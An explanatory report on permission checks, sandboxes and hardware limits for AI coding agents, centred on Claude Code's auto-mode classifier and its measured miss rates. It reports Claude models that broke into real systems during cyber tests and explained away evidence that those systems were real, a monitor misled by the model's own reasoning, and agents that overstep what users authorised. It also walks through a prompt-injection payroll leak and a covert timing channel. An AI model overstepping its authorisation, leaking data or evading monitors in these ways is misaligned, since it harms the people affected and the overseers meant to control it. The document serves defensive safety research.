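The simplest check is to ask a person. Claude Code originally showed the developer every file change and shell command and waited for approval before proceeding. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced an alternative in March 2026, calls this default "purposefully conservative" and notes that it kept developers from starting a large task and walking away.

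The alternative, auto mode, leaves the decision to a classifier, a trained model that sorts its inputs into categories, here "allow" and "block". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the developer can review them later in the project's version history.
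3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. A quick first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass flags the action, the classifier goes through the same input again, this time with written-out reasoning, and the second answer counts.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

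The classifier's input contains the user's messages and the requested actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. But this also means the classifier can't look up which job belongs to a user who writes "cancel my job".

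Some limits are fixed rules that need no judgement. The user can list commands that may never run, or the operating system can confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, programs in Claude Code's sandbox can't change files outside the working folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy, a separate program that connects only to approved servers. These limits also apply to any further programs that a command starts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an outside survey of such products, describes the same limit on writing files.

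Of these checks, the sandbox is most like the interlock on the hoist. It acts when a program tries to open a file or a connection, regardless of how the command is worded.

### How people answer the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve carelessly, because most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they seem to read some requests more carefully than others.

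Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and the dangerous command never ran.

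The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier, given the same commands, stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

A person who reviewed every command after the classifier would have raised the number caught from 937 to only 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The two checks seem to have trouble with some of the same commands, so together they catch fewer than they would if their misses were unrelated.

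Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. People usually call this decline in testers approval fatigue, and it resembles the habit of the Therac-25 operators who kept pressing "P".

The testers had less to lose than a developer working on a real project, so the 13.6% may be lower than it would be in ordinary use. Each tester also faced only one dangerous command, after prompts that were almost all harmless. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

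Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default, where it also claimed that adopters on its business plans produce about 25% more code submissions. Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, says Anthropic's Cat Wu had promised favourable data the month before. She said the risks from the main kinds of attack were "far lower" than with an average human reviewer. The gap between 143 and 937 is too large for modest flaws in the design to explain, but an outside group would need to repeat the test before anyone could rely on the exact rates.

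Many users had already weakened the manual check, much as factory workers disable interlocks that slow them down. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allowed nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules while it is active.

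Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the test with paid testers because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, which the announcement doesn't give.

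Auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan, beginning with release 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The handbook adds that a settings file inside a project can't switch auto mode on, which matters because other people may have written that file.

### How often the classifier is wrong

In March, Anthropic published the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, and 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few of these last cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

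The second pass accounts for part of the 17%. The first pass alone missed only 6.6% of these cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which would have caused 850 false alarms in the set of 10,000 instead of 40. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to have the project's history overwritten. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

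In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode from outside on requests of this difficult kind. They wrote 128 prompts for four routine tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting faulty services. A typical prompt was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in an environment that also contained other people's similar jobs. A fixed rule determined which ones the user had authorised the agent to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the authorisation.

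Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. Part of the reason is that the classifier, by design, never checks edits to files in the project folder, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones (64 of 91) and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones (22 of 69).

Higher stakes made the classifier stricter but not much more accurate. When Ji and colleagues moved the same jobs from a test system to a live one that other people shared, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no check.

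The study tested one model on artificial tasks in April 2026. Another model judged the actions and agreed with a human reviewer on 44 of 50. The results are good evidence that ambiguous requests are hard for the classifier, but they don't show how common such requests are.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
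| Anthropic, August: attacks written by outside testers, after corrections | not stated | 7% |
| Anthropic, August: commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, March: real cases from employees' sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues: actions that reached the classifier | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues: all actions | 142 | 81.0% |

The main difference is how visible the danger is. The paid testers' commands were plainly dangerous as written. In the tests with miss rates of 70% and 81%, a permitted command and a forbidden one might differ only in the name of a job, and Anthropic removes the information about who owned the job from the classifier's input. Ji and colleagues say that their rates aren't comparable with the 17% and reveal no flaw in how Anthropic measured it.

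Anthropic's 52 real cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to catch too. The tests also span several months, during which Anthropic kept changing the classifier. A single miss rate therefore means little unless the kind of action is specified.

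A check that receives only the text of a command can't detect some harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. A file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command removes only temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Their alternative first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project without internet access. A second model then reviews a summary of the changes, and the software restores the earlier copy unless that model approves them. Like the conflict monitor at a road junction, this method detects a violation after it has happened, but here the delay does no harm because nothing has left the copy yet.

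Harm occurred in 19.7% of 682 coding tasks with no approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with the new method. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a program the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 71.6%, 62.7% and 7.8%. The new method blocked 1.0% of harmless versions of the same tasks, while the same model without the summary blocked 61.8%. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so their auto mode figures don't apply to the version Anthropic ships.

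Even a software check with a miss rate of 6.7% or 7% lets some dangerous actions through, unlike the lever between two contactors, which physically prevents both from closing at once. If an agent attempts 20 dangerous actions in a year and each has an independent 7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%.

### What the sandbox adds

A sandbox gives a firmer limit, as long as it works and covers the right things. InfoQ (2026) summarises Anthropic's approach as having the environment set the hard boundary and the trained parts work inside it. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures convenience, not the share of harmful actions the sandbox stops.

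The premises of the interlock proof are harder to meet with a sandbox. Someone has to configure each opening in the sandbox for work that needs the network or the rest of the computer. The sandbox is also software, so an agent might find a way to alter it. An agent confined to the project folder can still delete everything in that folder.

Installation is another weak point. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox on Linux relies on separate packages that the user may have to install, and one of its filters is optional. Reversing contactors supplied without their electrical interlock have a similar weakness.

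Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a search through recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside the company's own sandbox tools, the search found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources. It also found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. In tests built by an outside partner, a configuration mistake had worse results.

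### Tests that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can attack computers. In a common format, "capture the flag", the model must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do without them.

In four such exercises, Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three on 30 July, and Anthropic added the fourth in an assessment published in September. The same partner had built all four. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

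| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious package in a public software library; 15 outside systems installed it |
| Internal research model | scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

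Each of the seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. At the time of the July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 test records, missed the fourth incident. A later search through roughly 481 million records found all four incidents and no others of similar severity.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a model failure, since the models had received false information about the internet. It revised that view in September because the models had repeatedly explained away evidence that the systems were real and had taken harmful actions to finish a narrow task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The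 research model had stopped its attack on its own after recognising a real target, but it continued in most replays from that point. Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out that the models kept to their assigned exercises instead of pursuing their own goals.

Anthropic then ran its permission classifier over records of the first three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5, 55% of those by Opus 4.7 and 7% of those by the research model. Anthropic judged that these blocks would have stopped two of the three incidents. The 7% figure may reflect an instruction to allow ordinary capture-the-flag work, which the third run closely resembled.

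A separate monitor that also received Mythos 5's written reasoning flagged about 1% of the model's actions. The reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor treated that description as true. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. This supports the decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the permission classifier, at least in cases like this.

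METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Until it reports, the account of what happened comes mainly from Anthropic's own analysis.

### Would unplugging the network have prevented the incidents?

Having no cable or radio link between the test machines and the internet would probably have prevented all four incidents, though this is an inference that nobody has tested. Each incident needed a path to the internet, and without a link there would have been none, regardless of the prompt or what the model concluded about its surroundings. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

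However, that belief is about isolation in general, which software could have provided. In these tests the isolation was missing, not defeated by an attack, and neither company knew. Either a working firewall or a short check before each run that no outside address responded would have been enough. A cable has the advantage that a person can see whether it is plugged in, but this helps only if somebody looks and can enter the room where the machines are.

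A complete disconnection would also have stopped the tests if the model was running in a distant data centre, because the test machines have to exchange messages with it. Anthropic now asks partners to allow only one outside connection, to the model's interface, and to verify this before every test. Cutting that link too would require moving the computers that run the model into the isolated site. Otherwise the link needs its own limit, either in software or through one of the physical disconnection devices that engineers have proposed.

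Two other incidents from the same summer differed in whether the model was meant to be isolated. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment, then reached systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A physical gap would presumably have made more difference there, because the software isolation failed. In the second incident, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Disconnecting it would have prevented those actions, but would also have made the test as designed impossible.

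Companies may still decide that connecting an agent to the live web isn't worth the risk. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. The tests are less realistic without that access.

### Where software does better

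The best argument for software checks is that many harmful actions differ from useful ones only in their meaning. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one may be a leak. The commands look alike and use the same cable, so a relay could only block both uploads or allow both. Anthropic changed its classifier to check whether the destination is public or private before the upload runs.

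Software can also improve within weeks, whereas changing the soldered card in traffic cabinets requires a technician to visit every junction. In a two-week pilot, the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and passed some of the successful ones to Anthropic. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had withheld. The miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%, although the change also made the classifier miss about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught.

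Some users already combine the checks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company marketing piece, describes engineers at the self-driving firm Nuro who forbid the most dangerous commands and let the classifier judge the rest. An engineer at the software company Gusto still approves each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. The fixed rules block actions that are never acceptable, and the person reviews a few decisions instead of hundreds.

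Some software can be proved to meet its specification. In 2009 a research group in Sydney completed a computer-checked proof of this for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of C code and leaves most of an operating system's work to programs outside it. It comes much closer than ordinary systems to what Anderson asked for in 1972, a mechanism small enough to be shown to be correct. Later proofs established that a properly configured seL4 keeps programs from changing data they have no permission to change.

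These proofs assume that the processor and a small amount of low-level code work correctly. Under those assumptions, a rule such as "this program may not write to that memory" holds for every sequence of commands, as the hoist's rule does. Claude Code's sandbox lacks this assurance because it depends on the Linux and macOS kernels, which are far larger and have no such proof. A classifier is even harder to verify, because a proof needs an exact specification and nobody has written one for "delete only what the user meant".

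## Designs for hardware limits on an AI agent's computer

A physical limit on an agent's computer would still hold if the operating system failed. Some of the parts are cheap and already on sale, but there is little evidence for using them on agents, and it consists mostly of prototypes, simulations and arguments.

### One-way network links

A data diode is a network link that can physically carry data in only one direction. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, but in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) describe building one for about $70. They used two converters that turn network signals into light and ran an optical fibre from the transmitter of one to the receiver of the other. The sending converter works only if its own receiver detects light, so a splitter sends part of its beam back to that receiver. The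 other converter's transmitter has no fibre attached and is covered with electrical tape.

No message can make the diode carry light backwards. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but an intruder who finds a flaw in its software could change its rules.

The drawback is that the receiving computer can't request missing data again. To measure the effect, Story and den Besten sent a gigabit of random data 10,000 times with each setup. With netcat, a common transfer program, 93.89% of the transfers arrived intact, compared with 100% for their own short program, which was limited to 500 megabits per second. Nearly all the losses occurred because the receiving program read the data too slowly.

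These tests measured reliability, not security. The researchers also connected the two computers with an ordinary two-way cable to automate the tests. In a real installation, that cable would let data bypass the diode.

For an agent that works on private files, an inward-pointing diode would let documents in but stop the agent from sending anything out, even if planted text had hijacked it. The agent couldn't request a web page or run a search, though, so somebody else would have to choose what to send in. The model would also have to run on the agent's side of the diode, because a model in an outside data centre would need to receive the private text to answer.

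### A switch between private files and the outside network

Many tasks need traffic in both directions, but not necessarily to both places at once. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for protecting AI systems against very capable attackers, prohibits external connections. It also reprints a US government security control that mentions a milder method, "disconnecting external network interfaces except when explicitly needed".

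A changeover switch could keep an agent's computer from connecting to a private server and the internet at the same time. Suppose an accountant's agent and its model both run on one machine in a locked office. The machine's only network cable leads to a hand-operated switch with two positions. "Private" connects the machine to a server with the payroll files, and "outside" connects it to the internet. The switch breaks one connection before it makes the other, so the two never overlap.

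The private files can still leak:

1. With the switch at "outside", the agent reads a web page about tax rates. An attacker has planted an instruction in the page to collect salary data and send it to a certain address.
2. The accountant turns the switch to "private". The agent opens the payroll files, as the job requires, and keeps a copy in memory.
3. The agent reports that it needs the tax tables again and waits. The accountant turns the switch back to "outside".
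4. The agent sends the copy to the attacker's address.

At 100 megabits per second, a one-megabyte file takes 0.08 seconds to send, so the accountant has no time to react. The leak happens even though the switch works correctly, because the rule covers the connections, while the danger depends on what the computer already holds. The two valves that fed one tank had the same problem, since the danger there depended on what was already in the tank. A leak could also happen without an attacker if the agent typed an employee's name and salary into a search engine by mistake.

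Inspecting outgoing traffic does not reliably prevent leaks. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a security design for agents on supercomputers, points out that a hijacked agent may leak data through a legitimate encrypted connection. The design therefore checks whether the agent should have read or sent anything at all, and doesn't rely only on recognising sensitive content.

### Erasing memory or locking the way back

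One fix is to erase the machine's memory at every changeover. The switch could have a middle position that cuts the machine's power, and a timer would hold the switch there until the memory chips have lost their contents. The machine would then start from a drive that it can't write to.

That requires a write-protect switch that blocks the electrical signal a drive needs to change its contents. Some write-protect switches don't block it, such as the slider on an SD memory card, which is only a marker that the card reader detects and the computer may ignore. Any other part that keeps data without power, such as a second drive or a rewritable chip on the network card, would also need protection.

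Complete erasure prevents the agent from carrying salaries out of the payroll files, but also from bringing in tax rates it has looked up. It also slows the agent down. If a restart takes three minutes, a job with 20 changeovers includes an hour of restarting.

The other repair is a latch that lets the switch move from "outside" to "private" but not back until someone has erased the machine. The agent can look up the tax rates first and then apply them to the payroll. If it discovers halfway through that it needs another rate, it has to start again or ask the accountant. It also can't email the finished payroll, so a person has to carry the file out of the private side, and might unknowingly carry out other data hidden in it.

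The planted instruction can still reach the agent despite the latch. The agent can no longer send the salaries out, but it might delete or alter them. Write-protecting the payroll files and giving the agent a separate blank drive for its results would prevent that, though the results could still be wrong.

| Arrangement | Can the agent send private data out? | Can it use outside facts on private files? | Main cost |
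|---|---|---|---|
| Plain changeover switch | yes, after the next changeover | yes | someone has to operate it |
| Switch with erasure | no | no | the agent starts from nothing each time |
| Switch with one-way latch | no | yes | no further look-ups, and a person delivers the result |
| Inward data diode | no | yes | the agent can't request anything |

The "no" entries assume that the hardware is intact, the erasure is complete and the machine has no other connection, such as a wireless card.

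Software could reduce these drawbacks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving an agent a separate context window (the text available to a model while it works) for each task and each person it serves. It also describes agents that handle placeholders instead of real data. An agent on the outside could write a letter containing "SALARY-17", and a trusted program would check the permission and fill in the figure. But that program needs access to both the private files and the outgoing letters, so it connects the two sides that the switch was supposed to separate.

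### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for limiting the damage from prompt injection, the planting of text that a model mistakes for instructions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change things or communicate with the outside.

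A new session begins with a fresh context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs supervision by a person or through some other reliable check.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can stop the attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by keeping it away from sensitive data, or by having a person check each draft before it goes to an unknown address. Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and reports no tests of it.

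The changeover switch can't enforce this rule because it controls only what is connected at any given moment, while the rule covers the whole session. By step 4 of the payroll example, the agent had all three properties, although the private files and the internet were never connected at the same time.

The switch is also too strict in some cases. Meta's guideline allows an internal coding agent to have private access and make changes, as long as its inputs are trustworthy. Pairwise exclusion can't implement an "at most two of three" rule for agents, just as it couldn't for circuit breakers. The switch positions also don't match the properties, because "Private" gives the agent [C] as well as [B] if the agent can write to the files.

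Trapped keys could limit an agent to any two of three properties in a session: access to the incoming feed, access to private files, and the power to send or change anything. Each property would have a lock that opens only when a key is trapped in it, and there would be two keys for the three locks. A lock would release its key only after the machine's memory had been erased. Someone would still have to decide which inputs are trustworthy. A lock can control the cable from a colleague's computer, but it can't filter out a spam message that the colleague has forwarded.

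This scheme is stricter than Meta's advice. Meta accepts a session that starts with web access and then makes a "one-way switch to [B]" by disabling communication, like the payroll latch. Over the whole session that agent has all three properties, but not in the order an attacker needs: planted text, then private data, then a way out. A less restrictive interlock would record whether the machine has received outside text and whether it has received private data, and once it had received both, keep the outgoing line disconnected until erasure. Both schemes are inferred from the rule and have not been tested.

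### Who moves the switch

An agent that works overnight can't wait for an accountant to turn a handle, so the owner may replace the handle with a relay. If the agent's software can operate the relay, the two connections are still kept apart, but the agent chooses when to switch between them, so the limit is mostly a software check again. A hijacked agent that controls erasure could also skip it. Having a separate timer or computer control both the relay and the erasure, with no input from the agent's machine, would avoid these problems.

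Another option is a touch key, a small device that cryptographically signs a request to approve it, but only after somebody touches the key. A program can't supply the touch, so the agent can't approve its own requests while the office is empty. But many of these keys have no screen, so the touch is evidence that a person was there, not that the person knew what the key was signing. A hijacked computer could display "look up tax rates" while asking the key to approve releasing the payroll. A key with its own screen would help if the request is short enough to read there and the computer can't alter the display.

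The agent might also persuade the person. In the payroll example, it only had to truthfully report that it needed the tax tables. Meta gives "a user blindly confirming a warning" as an example of how a design that satisfies its rule can still fail. Anthropic's paid testers, clicking on a screen, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. People might be more careful with a physical switch, which that experiment didn't test. A latch seems safer than either a screen prompt or an ordinary switch, because whatever the agent tells people, they can't turn the switch back without erasing the machine.

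### Structural limits in software

Some researchers look for the same kind of separation in software. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argues that a system that reasons about actions should be unable to carry them out. The design, published in April with a working program, splits an agent into two processes. One contains the language model and can only propose actions. The other has access to files and the network, and checks each proposal before acting on it:

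1. Fixed rules allow or forbid actions by type and target, such as any attempt to read stored login keys.
2. A list of 37 dangerous patterns and a small trained classifier examine what the rules leave open. Either can block the action.
3. A different language model, which receives the action but none of the conversation, judges unclear cases, up to 100 a day by default.
4. A person decides the rest. If nobody answers within 300 seconds, the program refuses the action.

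The program also labels data when it reads a sensitive file. If the agent later tries to send that data out, the label is supposed to reveal the attempt, however many steps came in between. This directly addresses the payroll leak, and it restricts the agent less than erasure does because the agent can keep working with both sides.

The data is hard to track because the agent can rephrase a salary list, and the checking process has no access to how the model produced a sentence. To catch every leak, the process would have to label everything the agent writes after opening the payroll, so it would block harmless messages too, as the latch does.

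Fokou assumed that an attacker already controlled the model and fed 280 harmful actions straight into the program's checks. With the default settings, the program blocked all but three (98.9%) and raised no false alarms. The strictest settings blocked all 280. Fokou both designed and tested the system, so attackers who study it may do better. Even if the 280 actions were a fair sample of real attacks, a program that blocked all of them could still miss about 1% of real attacks.

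A startup test would be useful with any kind of isolation. The agent's process tries to write a file, read a file, open a forbidden connection and reach the checking process. If any attempt succeeds, the program does not start.

Fokou's separation assumes that the operating system is sound. It also doesn't cover an agent that persuades its user to do the harm by hand, or leaks through timing or other side effects. A cable switch wouldn't depend on the operating system, but it can't distinguish a payroll file from a holiday calendar on the same server, which software might be able to do.

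### Computers in a shared data centre

Many agents run on rented machines in a data centre, where the customer can't turn a switch or pull out a cable. The customer usually rents a virtual machine, which is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate computer. Its network connections are made in software, and cutting the physical computer's power would also stop other customers' work.

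*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses features of the processor to isolate the agent more strongly. It puts the agent in one virtual machine and the program that supervises it in another. The processor and its firmware keep the two apart and protect both from the operator's own software. The agent's machine has no network or storage of its own, so every request passes through the supervisor, which applies the rules, holds the passwords and keeps a log. The rules still apply even if the agent takes over its entire virtual machine, including the operating system.

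The researchers built a working prototype, checked its functions in an emulator, and estimated its speed on a small development board that approximates the intended hardware. File access and short messages slowed by less than 15%, while network capacity fell by half or more. The researchers expect this to matter little for typical agent tasks, which don't move much data.

The processor enforces the wall, but the rules are software, and the supervisor's software has to handle hostile requests correctly. The design doesn't cover physical attacks, and it doesn't remove every hidden channel, because the two virtual machines and the operator's programs share a chip. For example, an agent could send data by switching between heavy and light work while an accomplice's program on the same chip measures changes in its own speed. At an assumed ten bits per second, a one-megabyte payroll file would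 take more than nine days to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take about 13 seconds. Separate computers would remove this channel but cost more than renting a share of one.

### Slowing the processor

In July 2026, Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton proposed circuits inside the AI chip that slow an AI model while it is running (*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*). Unlike a full shutdown, the slowdown can be gradual and can leave other programs on the chip mostly unaffected.

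Language models depend heavily on fast memory close to the processor's cores. The researchers simulated ten ways to restrict memory on a model of Nvidia's A100 chip and chose four. The table gives the loss of speed when the chip has an eighth of the normal resource, or eight times the normal delay:

| Restriction | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| smaller shared cache | 80% | 3% |
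| slower access to the shared cache | 3% | 80% |
| fewer replies from the shared cache | 66% | 19% |
| fewer accesses to the memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

No single restriction slows both phases strongly, so a designer would need at least two. Of six other programs, including scientific and graphics software, all but one lost far less speed than the language model. Switching off cores, by contrast, slowed nearly every program.

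The circuits would be small, with the largest needing about 10,700 one-bit storage cells. After a cut, the speed settled within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. At the stated clock rate of 1,410 megahertz, the longer figure is about 57 microseconds. The paper gives it as about 50 milliseconds, but either is fast enough. These results all come from simulation, and no chip contains the circuits yet.

The proposal assumes an attacker who controls all the software but can't alter the chip. Since no program can reach the restriction, the agent can't lift it. Ma and colleagues also argue that rewriting the model's code would recover little speed, because the code they simulated already adapts well to limited resources.

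Who decides to slow the chip, and on what evidence, is still an open question. The researchers suggest either a detector on the chip, which would depend on progress in understanding what models compute, or a signed message from a trusted authority. They leave the problem of detecting misbehaviour to others. If the decision comes from a program that the agent can deceive, the limit is no more reliable than that program.

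Throttling also doesn't block any action. At an 80% loss of speed, the model takes ten seconds instead of two to write a harmful command, and the computer that carries out the command may still run at full speed. Slowing the model gives people time to intervene in a long attack, but not enough to stop one short command from deleting a file.

### Guarantee processors for AI chips

The most ambitious design, proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would pair every powerful AI chip with a "guarantee processor." This processor would sit between the chip and everything else and could read the data and instructions that pass between them. A sealed enclosure would protect both the chip and the guarantee processor. If someone tried to open it, separate circuits would wipe the secret keys inside and could also disable the chip permanently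 by burning out tiny fuses.

The guarantee processor could confirm, for example, that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the details. It could also enforce rules, such as refusing to continue a very large training run without a licence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the processor would need a reliable clock, enough speed for its calculations, and its own protection in case an attacker gets through the enclosure. Inspectors could check for secret changes by comparing scans of randomly selected chips with the published design.

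Petrie and colleagues present a design rather than a working device, but they are confident that some version is feasible. They expect that very high physical security could take several years to achieve and that early versions would have to compromise. If people can trust the hardware, a regulator or treaty partner could use mechanisms of this kind to find out who is running what, where and on how many chips, without exposing trade secrets. Engineers still have to make the mechanisms efficient and fit them into existing data centres.

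The rules would be easy to change, which is useful but also a weakness. As with the memory key in a traffic cabinet, the hardware would enforce whatever list it contained. Petrie and colleagues suggest that updates could require signatures from several states, so that no state could rewrite the rules alone. They also suggest that a chip should stop working if it misses a regular update, which might be due every three months. That would keep the rules current, but anyone able to block an update could eventually shut down every chip that needed it.

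These processors are also better suited to governing large computations than to restraining one agent. Powerful chips without them will remain in use, and smaller models can run on ordinary computers. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, compares defences against five threats from freely downloadable models, and argues that neither hardware, software, institutions nor legal liability covers all five on its own.

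Even a perfect guarantee processor would have the same difficulty as software permission checks in judging what an operation means. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that looks for security flaws in a computer. The calculations may be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so the processor would have no way to distinguish the two.
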